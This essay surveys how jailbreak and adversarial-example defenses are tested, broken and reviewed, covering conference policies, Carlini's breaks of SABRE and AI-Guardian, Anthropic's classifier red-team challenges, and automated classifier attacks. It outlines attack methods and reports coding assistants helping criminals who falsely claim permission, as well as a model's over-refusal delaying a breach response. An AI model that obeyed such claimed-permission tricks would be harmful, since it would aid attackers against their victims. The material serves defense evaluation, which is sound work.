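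NeurIPS has moved in the same direction. Its main call encourages "in-depth analysis of existing methods" that gives new insight into their limitations. But the negative results type it introduced in 2026 sets a high bar for significance and originality. NeurIPS (2026) gives two examples: a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and a study showing that the usual explanations of why neural networks generalize don't work. Both overturned widely held beliefs. A paper showing that one little-known jailbreak defense fails would have trouble meeting that standard.

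NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers along with the discussion with the authors, and ICLR publishes those of rejected papers too. IEEE S&P prints a summary of up to 500 words inside each accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors can add a reply of the same length. The summary contains less than full reviews would, but anyone who downloads the paper also gets any concerns the committee had.

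### What artifact evaluators check

The written rules differ most on code. USENIX introduced an open-science policy in 2025 and now expects authors to supply their artifacts when they submit, so that reviewers can use them. It accepts a paper only on condition that those artifacts remain available. ACM CCS only encouraged artifact evaluation in 2025, but for 2026 its reviewers may reject a paper if missing artifacts prevent them from assessing a central contribution. At NeurIPS, code is optional, and answering "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason for rejection. IEEE S&P and NDSS are closer to NeurIPS than to USENIX on this point.

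Authors can still withhold material if they explain why. For example, USENIX accepts that releasing an attack before defenses are in place could help real attackers, and jailbreak researchers can often make that argument. JBShield appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, the first year of the policy, but its modified attack was not public when Derya and Sunar re-tested the defense.

IEEE S&P offers three badges for accepted papers. "Available" means the artifact is in a permanent public archive, which rules out a personal website or an ordinary GitHub repository. "Functional" means it works on machines other than the authors' own. "Results Reproduced" requires at least two evaluators to obtain the paper's main results within some tolerance, though authors may propose a smaller version of a long experiment.

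The evaluators have limited time and equipment. NDSS's *Call for AEC Members* says the committee will consist mainly of graduate students and postdocs, who should expect to spend 10 to 15 hours on each artifact. The NDSS *Call for Artifacts* says the experiments should take at most a day on an ordinary desktop computer. A standard GCG test with 100 harmful requests needs about 25.6 million queries, so evaluators would have to test only a few requests or check the model's saved answers.

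Even with more time, evaluators would mostly miss bugs in the attack, because a bug that makes the attack fail on the authors' machine will also make it fail on the evaluators' machine. An expert might find the bug in ten hours, but finding it isn't the evaluator's job.

### SABRE at IEEE S&P 2024

SABRE, a defense by Diallo and Patras, had such a bug. It protects image classifiers, and they also tested it on speech recordings. SABRE filters each input to remove an attacker's changes, then passes the result to an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time against SABRE and 29% of the time against the best earlier defense. IEEE S&P 2024 accepted the paper.

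Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out that Diallo and Patras had reported a mathematically impossible result in their defense paper. They had tested their defense on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Defense papers usually let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3. Diallo and Patras also tried a limit of 0.5 and reported more than 60% accuracy. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

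Changing a pixel of brightness *v* to a medium grey of 0.5 means changing it by |*v* − 0.5|. This is never more than 0.5, because *v* lies between 0 and 1. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 may therefore turn every image in the collection into the same plain grey square. The classifier then has nothing to distinguish a 3 from an 8, and whichever digit it answers will be right for about one image in ten. No defense can have an accuracy above 10% at that limit, however good it is. (Carlini's technical paper quotes an accuracy of about 93% for the same limit, an estimate that GPT-4 read off a figure. That is just as impossible.)

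Carlini shared his criticisms of the evaluation with Diallo and Patras and printed their replies word for word in the technical paper. They called the reasoning about the grey image "theoretically sound" but said it did not guarantee that any attack method would find such a change. That is true of the attacks they ran, but an attacker can use a grey square without searching for it. In effect, they conceded that the figure measured how well particular attacks worked, not how robust the defense was.

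Another sign of trouble was that SABRE's accuracy on the speech recordings rose from 83.6% with no attack to 95.7% under a 20-step attack. Diallo and Patras explained that SABRE filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so under attack it also removes noise that was already in the recordings. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the input unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

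Carlini (2024) lists further problems with the evaluation of SABRE in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. Diallo and Patras had written that SABRE was "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks," but they had not designed any attack for SABRE. They replied that "adaptive" meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input, a definition their paper did not give, and that they had left attacks designed against SABRE to future work. They also considered attacks without gradients to be outside their threat model, although an attacker who can compute gradients can choose not to use them.

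The comparison with earlier defenses was unreliable too. One of them, ME-Net, cleans up images in a similar way to SABRE, and Tramèr and colleagues had broken it in 2020. Diallo and Patras knew this but neither mentioned it in their paper nor tried a similar attack on SABRE. They replied that they had included ME-Net only as a benchmark because it resembled their method. They also reported that attacks on MNIST succeeded against adversarial training more than 70% of the time, while the original work had found 11%. They attributed this to training against a 7-step attack instead of a 40-step one. That may explain the difference, but readers who didn't know the original result would have thought SABRE improved on adversarial training far more than it did.

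Carlini then looked at the code. Diallo and Patras responded to his attacks with new versions, and he attacked each one.

| Version of SABRE | Why the original attack failed | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | the test code replaced a useful gradient with a crude substitute | removed the substitute | under 5% accuracy on MNIST, 0% with more attack steps; 0% on CIFAR-10 |
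| Second | a new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | put a substitute gradient in | attacks succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21% on MNIST |
| Third, May 2024 | a different rounding step had a gradient of zero | skipped the rounding while searching for an attack | accuracy fell from 90% to 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth, June 2024 | each step of the attack made the classifier more accurate | reversed the direction of the steps | accuracy fell from 100% to 4% |

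Each change affected a single line of code. All four versions showed forms of gradient masking, although Diallo and Patras had reported checking for it.

The second version kept some robustness on MNIST, where it rounded every pixel to black or white. Rounding gives some protection because an attacker who can add only 0.3 to a black pixel can't make it round to white. But researchers had reported in 2017 that attacks on rounding alone succeeded 13% of the time, so the rest of SABRE seemed to weaken the defense. Carlini got the CIFAR-10 result for this version from a model he had trained himself, because Diallo and Patras had not supplied one.

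They accepted that the first attack worked, then said that rounding had always been part of the defense and that they had left it out of the paper because it was unimportant. When Carlini broke the second version, they told him that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment, but gave him neither the code nor a description. He emailed them six times in six weeks and then asked the program chairs of IEEE S&P for help. After several exchanges with the chairs he still had nothing to test, so he published his account on May 6, two weeks before the conference. The third version arrived later that month, and he broke it the same day.

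The fourth version contained no rounding, although Diallo and Patras had earlier said several times that rounding was necessary. They said this version was the code behind the original experiments. When Carlini ran the standard attack on it, accuracy was 100%, not the 93% in the paper, so this code could not have produced the published result. He sent them altered images that fooled it, but they did not confirm whether the images worked. This is Carlini's account, and the printed replies from Diallo and Patras cover the original evaluation but not the later versions.

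A permanent copy of the code from the time of submission would have settled which version the paper described. ACM CCS now forbids authors to change online artifacts after a deadline, and USENIX has authors resubmit the link they gave the reviewers. Neither rule would have exposed the first bug, because running the original test code unchanged would not have revealed the weakness. A reviewer who knew the argument about the grey image wouldn't have needed the code to find the problem.

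### AI-Guardian, a year earlier

IEEE S&P had accepted a similar paper in 2023. AI-Guardian, also a defense for image classifiers, relies on three secrets. It overwrites a secret set of pixels in each image with a secret pattern, and the classifier outputs secretly shuffled labels, which AI-Guardian then unshuffles. Its developers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to learn these secrets.

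In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) used only the access that the original threat model allowed to recover which pixels AI-Guardian overwrites, the pattern it writes there, and how it shuffles labels. He first sent the defended classifier a black image, then images with a single lit pixel. If lighting a pixel didn't change the classifier's scores, AI-Guardian must have been overwriting it. For MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel images, this takes 785 queries. He worked out the label shuffle from the undefended model by checking which wrong label was easiest to produce for each digit, then searched for a pattern that fit the scores he had already collected. Each step worked on all 100 newly trained models he tested it on.

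AI-Guardian's developers had claimed a robustness of 98%. Carlini's complete attack reduced the official models' accuracy to 0% and made them give the specific wrong label he chose for 92% of images. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under his direction. The developers acknowledged that the attack worked.

AI-Guardian had a clearly stated threat model, but the defense failed against an attack that the threat model covered. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defense to rely on a small secret only if attackers can't work it out, and AI-Guardian's developers hadn't shown that they couldn't. Requiring every paper to include a threat model doesn't ensure that anybody has tested the defense against the attacker described there.

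The paper's own results also contained warning signs. Attackers who could replace the central 90% of an image supposedly succeeded less than 15% of the time, although nearly all of a handwritten digit lies in that area. Another figure showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other.

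Carlini chose both papers because their results looked wrong, so they are not typical of the conference. But they show that a leading security conference accepted impossible figures two years in a row. Jailbreak defenses are harder to review because text attacks have no agreed limit at which a reviewer can calculate the best possible result, so a reviewer cannot tell from the figure alone whether a reported 2% is sound.

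### Pitfalls in 72 papers on language models

*Chasing Shadows* is a broader review of papers at these conferences that use language models for security work or study the security of the models themselves. Fifteen researchers searched the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of the four security conferences and four software engineering conferences, and found 72 papers that depended on language models. Two people independently read each paper and looked for nine pitfalls, including test data that had leaked into a model's training data, unchecked labels from a language model, and conclusions about large models drawn from small ones.

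All 72 papers had at least one pitfall. Their authors had discussed only 15.7% of the instances, counting those that were only likely to be present. One pitfall accounts for many of the undiscussed instances. In 62 papers, the description of at least some models was too vague to identify the exact version, and none of the 62 discussed the problem. Excluding that pitfall, authors had discussed roughly a fifth of the instances.

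A pitfall also doesn't make a result wrong, and some are hard to avoid because companies rarely disclose what they trained their models on. Papers on the safety of generative AI had on average about 1.8 of the nine pitfalls throughout their methods, fewer than papers on finding or repairing software vulnerabilities. The survey doesn't show whether security conferences are better at requiring adaptive attacks and threat models, as they are known for doing, because the nine pitfalls don't include the lack of either and the survey covered no machine learning conferences.

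Experiments in *Chasing Shadows* show how much the vague descriptions can matter. The researchers gave a model a secret key, told it not to reveal the key, and tried to extract it with 16 kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. They planned 1,000 attempts for each version of each model. This tests whether a model protects a secret, which is not quite the same as whether it refuses harmful requests.

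Attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on the January 2024 version. Readers of a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would not know which version it used. The rates for two versions of GPT-4 were much closer, at 9.6% and 8.1%, and the rates for three versions of GPT-4o were between 0.1% and 1.0%.

Compression had even larger effects on open models. People often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, a process called quantization, so that it fits on a smaller computer. The researchers tested compressed models from two popular sources, Ollama and TheBloke.

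| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Strong compression usually made a model easier to attack, but Ollama's version of Llama 2 became harder to attack. The two 4-bit versions of CodeLlama are supposed to be the same model at the same level of compression, yet attacks succeeded on one almost four times as often as on the other.

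Suppose a team measures its baseline on TheBloke's 4-bit CodeLlama and then tests its defense on Ollama's. A defense that did nothing would appear to cut the attack success rate from 58% to 15%. A careful team would use the same copy for both measurements, but a second team comparing its own defense with the published 15% could easily use the other copy without knowing it, because both teams would report the model as "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit."

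### How much the venues differ in practice

Under their written rules, USENIX Security and ACM CCS now ask for more than NeurIPS does, especially for code, while IEEE S&P and NDSS ask for less than those two. Most of the evidence about what reviewers accept is older than the new rules. Olszewski and colleagues' study of code from the four security conferences covers papers only through 2022, and SABRE and AI-Guardian were accepted under the policy of IEEE S&P, where releasing code is still voluntary.

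Defenses from both machine learning and security conferences have failed under stronger attacks. The failures include the image defenses from machine learning conferences that Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. broke, and SABRE, AI-Guardian and JBShield from security conferences. These cases don't show how often defenses from each kind of conference fail, because the security papers weren't a random sample and nobody counted how many similar defenses held up.

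Carlini seems to think that defenses that fail are more common at machine learning conferences. After breaking SABRE, he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next image defense at a top security conference before he published his own attack. He left out machine learning conferences because there were "too many of those." Those conferences also publish far more papers, so the share of their defenses that fail may be no higher. He had hoped that dozens of people would be racing to break defenses at the most prestigious security conferences, and was surprised that they weren't. Security conferences value attack papers, but that apparently isn't enough to get every defense they accept attacked.

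He also thinks that security reviewers are more drawn to bold claims of near-perfect robustness than to small improvements. He made the same complaint about machine learning reviewers in 2020. Many researchers submit to both kinds of conference, so their incentives probably don't change completely with the venue.

The re-examinations described so far don't compare how well defenses from different venues survive, and *Chasing Shadows* groups its main results by topic rather than venue. Researchers making a direct comparison would have to attack about 60 defenses from each kind of venue to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 90% and 70%. They would also have to allow for papers submitted to a security conference after a machine learning conference rejected them, or vice versa.

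The new artifact rules make an easier comparison possible, between defenses that USENIX Security published before 2025 and those it has published since. Attackers prefer defenses they can download, so if the rules work, researchers will probably re-test more of USENIX's defenses and find more failures there than at a conference where the code is missing. At first, this might look like a decline in quality.

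## What deployers need to learn from a defense paper

Reviewers decide whether a defense is worth publishing. A deployer, meaning an organization that runs a language model for users, has to decide whether to put the defense in front of those users, how strict to make it and what to run beside it. A low attack success rate (ASR) on a benchmark settles little of this. The decision turns mostly on five quantities:

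- the effort behind each success, counted in hours, queries, money and skill, and whether the resulting jailbreak works on one request or on most requests of its kind
- the share of harmless requests that the defense refuses on the deployer's own traffic
- the delay and computing cost it adds, including whether users can still watch an answer appear as the model writes it
- how much protection it adds to the safeguards already in place
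- how quickly the deployer can repair it after somebody breaks it

Papers seldom report how long a defense takes to repair, but this can matter as much as its strength. Suppose somebody finds a new way past a filter every 60 days and the deployer notices at once. If each repair takes 3 days, the filter is open to attack 5% of the time, and if each takes 30 days, it is open half the time.

### One harmful request in 10,000

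Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 95% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter stops 95 of them. It also refuses 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so more than 99% of its refusals are mistakes. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change that share, so the only way to lower it much is to refuse fewer harmless requests.

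| Harmless requests refused | Mistaken refusals per million requests | Share of refusals that stop a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

A test on 200 harmless requests is too small to distinguish these rows. Even if the defense refuses none of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless requests with no refusals.

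The test requests also have to resemble the deployer's traffic. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed set several filters to block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions, and found that the filters blocked different shares of other collections of harmless requests. Many papers measure over-refusal only on questions written to sound dangerous, and nobody can convert that figure into a refusal rate for ordinary customers.

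False alarms also mostly affect particular users, such as chemists and security staff. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how the AI company Hugging Face dealt with a breach of its systems in July 2026. The company's main cloud-hosted language model refused to analyze the forensic data, which delayed the response.

### How Anthropic tested its classifiers

The fullest public account of a developer testing its own defense covers filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work. The team writes a "constitution," a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generates example requests and answers of each kind, and the team varies these by translating them or rewriting them in the style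 of known jailbreaks. The team trains two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's input, and the other scores Claude's answer as it is written and can cut it off partway.

A typical academic evaluation counts each harmful request separately. Sharma and colleagues instead looked for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful requests in a field. They argue that an amateur trying to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong, so one lucky answer would help them little.

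The defense's developers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants knew the system's general design and tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions.

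The attempts also exposed problems outside the classifiers. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had triggered. Many of the better reports exploited the grading, for example by eliciting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. A deployer therefore needs results for the whole deployed system and some idea of how the grading could be exploited.

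The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so no deployer could have used it. The team then built a version on a smaller model that needed less compute. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the work, the new version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which is too few to be statistically significant.

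Human attackers tested the paper's prototype, but the evidence of acceptable cost comes from its replacement, which had been tested only with automated attacks. Anyone who combined the two sets of figures would be describing a system that didn't exist.

Anthropic followed the paper with a public challenge in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The 3,700 hours are all participants' combined time, so they don't show how long each successful entrant needed.

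Participants in the challenge had easier conditions than a real attacker in two ways. An automated grader told them whether an answer was good enough, which an amateur with a real recipe could learn only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers. The challenge therefore measured how well the defense held up without repairs, but did not measure how quickly Anthropic would make them.

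### A cheaper successor

Attackers learned to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. An answer in code words can look harmless when it is checked without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. This worked better but took 50% more compute, so they put a classifier that needs little compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges.

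In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes as it generates text. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. A false alarm at this stage uses a little extra computation but does not cause a refusal, so the system can flag that many exchanges and still refuse only one in 2,000.

| Version | Computing cost of the safeguard (previous system = 100) | Serious breaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
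|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious break here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody in the program found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

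The fall in cost is large enough to leave no doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on a single break. If the final version were as easy to break as the previous one, attackers would average 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the payments partway through.

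The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for the previous system, the reduction is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Still, all the rates in the table are far below 1%, and they come from real traffic, which few academic papers can offer.

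### Later attacks, and what outsiders could not check

People outside the paid program did better than those in it. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then published an automated attack that needs to know only whether the classifier blocked each input. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack raised the average score on harmful questions from 0% to 25.5% against Constitutional Classifiers, and to 68% with basic extra prompting. The score measures how many of the expected technical details an answer contains. The attack also beat the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.

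One run against Constitutional Classifiers cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, roughly twice the number of chats in the whole public challenge. That price excludes months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, whereas an ordinary customer who set off the filter that often would probably have lost the account. A deployer would think the defense nearly worthless from the $330 alone, or very strong from the months of work alone.

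Both companies developed countermeasures to this attack. The institute recommends watching for patterns across many queries, but attackers who adapt can get past Sabolić and colleagues' version of that defense too.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of the exchange classifier that Anthropic had most recently deployed on three Claude models. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the same kind of attack evaded the classifier 92–100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. Cunningham and colleagues had found that earlier jailbreaks made Claude much worse at science. Its accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with another. They had warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that weakened the model less.

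Outsiders can check little of this. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of the system for security reasons. Nobody outside Anthropic can download the classifiers, change their thresholds or recount refusals on its traffic. The estimates of hours also rely partly on what participants said they had worked. The institute withheld parts of its algorithm and all its attack strings, so its result is hard to repeat too. Anyone can rerun an academic test on small open models with public prompts and code, but it covers a different model, different users and usually much weaker attackers.

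Results for one subject may not apply to another, so a deployer worried about fraud or harassment learns very little from a filter's record on nerve agents. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the institute needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content.

### Safeguards in combination

Deployers usually run several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same harmful prompts, the share that gets past both is

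*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. Two safeguards that each let through 20% would together let through 4% if their failures were unrelated, but 12% if the correlation were 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure whether seven safeguards on the open model Vicuna-7B fail on the same requests, and repeated the work on a Llama-2 model. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered whatever the defense, so any two safeguards will seem to fail together. To allow for this, they ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that. The estimates for individual pairs were imprecise, so some pairs may complement each other in ways the experiment missed.

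That comparison let the attacker write a new prompt for each safeguard. It shows which requests an attacker can get past both safeguards using separate prompts, but not whether one prompt gets past both. Neither result predicts what happens when someone attacks the whole stack, so Alotaibi and Ahmed tested that as well. Wherever the test was precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than the results for single safeguards had implied. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate measurements.

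Most of the seven safeguards added little protection. A separate model trained to recognize harmful text cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard lowered it only to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack got past the best safeguard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

One of the five ineffective layers was a probe of the model's internal state, similar in principle to Anthropic's. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones very well but blocked none of the attack prompts, because the attacker had optimized them so that the probe would classify them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their larger classifier made usefully different mistakes, but they measured this on about 7,000 stored conversations, whose writers hadn't been trying to evade that probe. The paid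 attacks on the final system are better evidence that the combination works.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Jiale Luo and Eric Han built combinations from 15 defenses that filter the input, change the input or filter the output. They discarded combinations that spoiled ordinary answers, then tested the rest against five attacks chosen to represent 19. No single defense was best everywhere, but some combinations stopped many more attacks with little loss of answer quality. Luo and Han also sort the options by whether a deployer cares most about security, answer quality or memory.

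*CASCADE* used published single-message attacks, while Alotaibi and Ahmed tailored their attacks to the safeguards, which probably explains much of the difference in tone. A deployer could use a comparison like *CASCADE* to draw up a shortlist, then pay someone to attack the best-performing combination as installed.

People who run open models on their own machines don't have a provider's filters to protect them, and Pratap and colleagues offer them a way to audit a defense before relying on it. The auditor writes down the condition the defense depends on, works out what the results would look like if that condition failed, and then runs the test. For example, one defense deletes words from the end of a prompt to try to remove the part that causes the jailbreak. If that works, deleting more words should catch more attacks. Pratap and colleagues varied the number of deleted words and the attack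 success rate (ASR) didn't change, so the deletions were doing nothing. They also tested a monitor that reads whole conversations, and it failed to flag 87.9% of successful jailbreaks.

Such an audit needs only a collection of public jailbreaks and no skill in designing attacks. It can show that a defense is useless, but passing it is little evidence that the defense will stop an attacker who adapts. Pratap and colleagues also found that, against any one kind of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense, so switching models may protect a deployer more than adding a filter.

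### The case for imperfect defenses

An expert can break nearly any defense, but most attackers aren't experts, and there is now some evidence of what real attackers type. On August 4, 2026, the security group Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompts that criminals had given to coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, recovered from the criminals' own computers. Its researchers saw no sophisticated tricks. According to IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, attackers usually just told the model they had permission, and it complied. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* adds that many claimed to own the target system or to be taking part in a bug bounty, a program that pays people to report flaws.

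These logs all concern computer crime and come from attackers who left them behind, so they may leave out more careful attackers. They still support testing against simple, known attacks, because a defense that fails when an attacker simply claims to have permission will fail in practice.

They also show the limits of such tests. Honest security testers make the same claims, so a filter that refused every request containing them would cause more cases like Hugging Face's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that attackers also split their projects into pieces that each looked harmless. A filter that reads one request at a time can't stop that, even if it scores well on a list of jailbreaks.

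Some developers don't seem to run even the simple tests. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model released in 2026, for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. A static evaluation with last year's public jailbreaks would have caught this before release. That test would have been especially worthwhile because the developer of an open model can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

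FAR.AI has also estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts, built by recombining known jailbreak techniques, against four leading models. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

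A figure like this is more useful to a deployer than an attack success rate because the deployer can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. But it measures the cost of an attack with only one set of tools. The UK institute's attack cost $330 per run against an earlier Anthropic system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people. FAR.AI calls its results a lower bound, and says that for some models an expert would find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

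### When one success is enough

The argument for imperfect defenses is strongest when harm grows with the number of successful attacks. If 1,000 people try to generate abusive messages and a filter stops 95% of them, it prevents 95% of the harm. But if 1,000 people want help with a weapon that could kill thousands, the same filter lets 50 through, and one of them may be enough to cause those deaths.

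Sharma and colleagues answer that making such a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, they would get every step of a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time. The researchers present a model of this kind as an illustration, and its main weakness is the assumption that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak gets answers to all the questions at once, and an attacker without one can keep retrying the questions that failed.

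An expert may need months to find a jailbreak, but anyone can paste it once it is public, as happened with DeepSeek. A filter that stops casual attackers today will keep stopping them only if the deployer repairs it before the expert's jailbreak spreads. For the gravest harms, a deployer needs to know how well the defense holds up against the best available attackers and how quickly repairs follow, neither of which a static test measures.

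A deployer controls only its own model. Someone refused by Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5 next, so as long as an equally capable model elsewhere costs $58 to break, a strong defense on one service prevents less harm than one would expect from its own figures.

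## Reviewing practices that would let results accumulate

Deployers and other researchers cannot rely on a defense until someone has attacked it seriously, and authors have little reason to attack their own defenses seriously while reviewers accept weaker tests. Researchers have proposed several remedies, many of them after years of breaking image defenses. None of these remedies seems to have been tested in a controlled trial, so the evidence for each comes mostly from fields that have tried something similar.

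### Checklists

*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), based on a conference talk, lists tests for image defenses, including attacks of at least 1,000 steps from ten or more random starting points, attacks that use no gradients, and purely random search. Above all, Carlini told authors to design attacks against their own specific defense. He compared stopping old attacks to changing a cipher so that it shifts each letter 14 places in the alphabet instead of 13, which defeats the old decoding method but makes the cipher no safer.

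Nine months later, Carlini and eight other researchers replaced the list with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a longer guide for reviewers as well as authors. The researchers wrote that anyone who has finished building a defense must "completely switch their frame of mind" and try to show that it doesn't work.

Tramèr and colleagues credit guidelines like the 2019 guide with a noticeable improvement in how papers test defenses. But five of the 13 defenses they broke came out in 2020.

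ME-Net shows how a paper can satisfy a reviewer's checklist and still be wrong. This image defense deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its developers ran attacks with and without gradients, restarted them from several random points, and designed two adaptive attacks. But each step of their main attack followed the gradient for only one random set of deleted pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 such sets per step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. For a version that also used adversarial training, it fell from 50% to 32%, even though adversarial training alone achieves more than 40%.

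Reviewers were also free to ignore the guide. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that authors had trouble following the advice because papers about breaking defenses usually present only the attack that finally worked. A newcomer can copy that attack without learning how its inventors found it.

A checklist is more useful for exposing bad tests than for certifying good ones. Anyone who had checked whether unlimited attacks on SABRE always succeeded would have noticed that its accuracy was impossible. That check doesn't carry over to text, but a checklist for jailbreak papers could still include checks of whether each attack works on the undefended model and whether extra attempts raise its success rate.

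### Records of the authors' own attempts

Two papers can list the same attacks after very different amounts of work. Conferences could require authors to log every attempt to break their own defense. Each entry would give the reason they thought the attempt might work, the settings, the hours and computation spent, the result, and whether the success rate was still rising when they stopped. Tramèr and colleagues did much of this for their own attacks, describing their guesses in the order they made them, including the wrong ones.

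Such a log can reveal a bug. The developers of one of the 13 defenses had run a standard attack with two formulas for its objective. The results normally differ by a few percentage points, but one version succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other 32%. The large gap made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious enough to read the code, where they found that the attack lacked a standard step. If the paper had reported only the stronger version, they would have had less reason to check the code.

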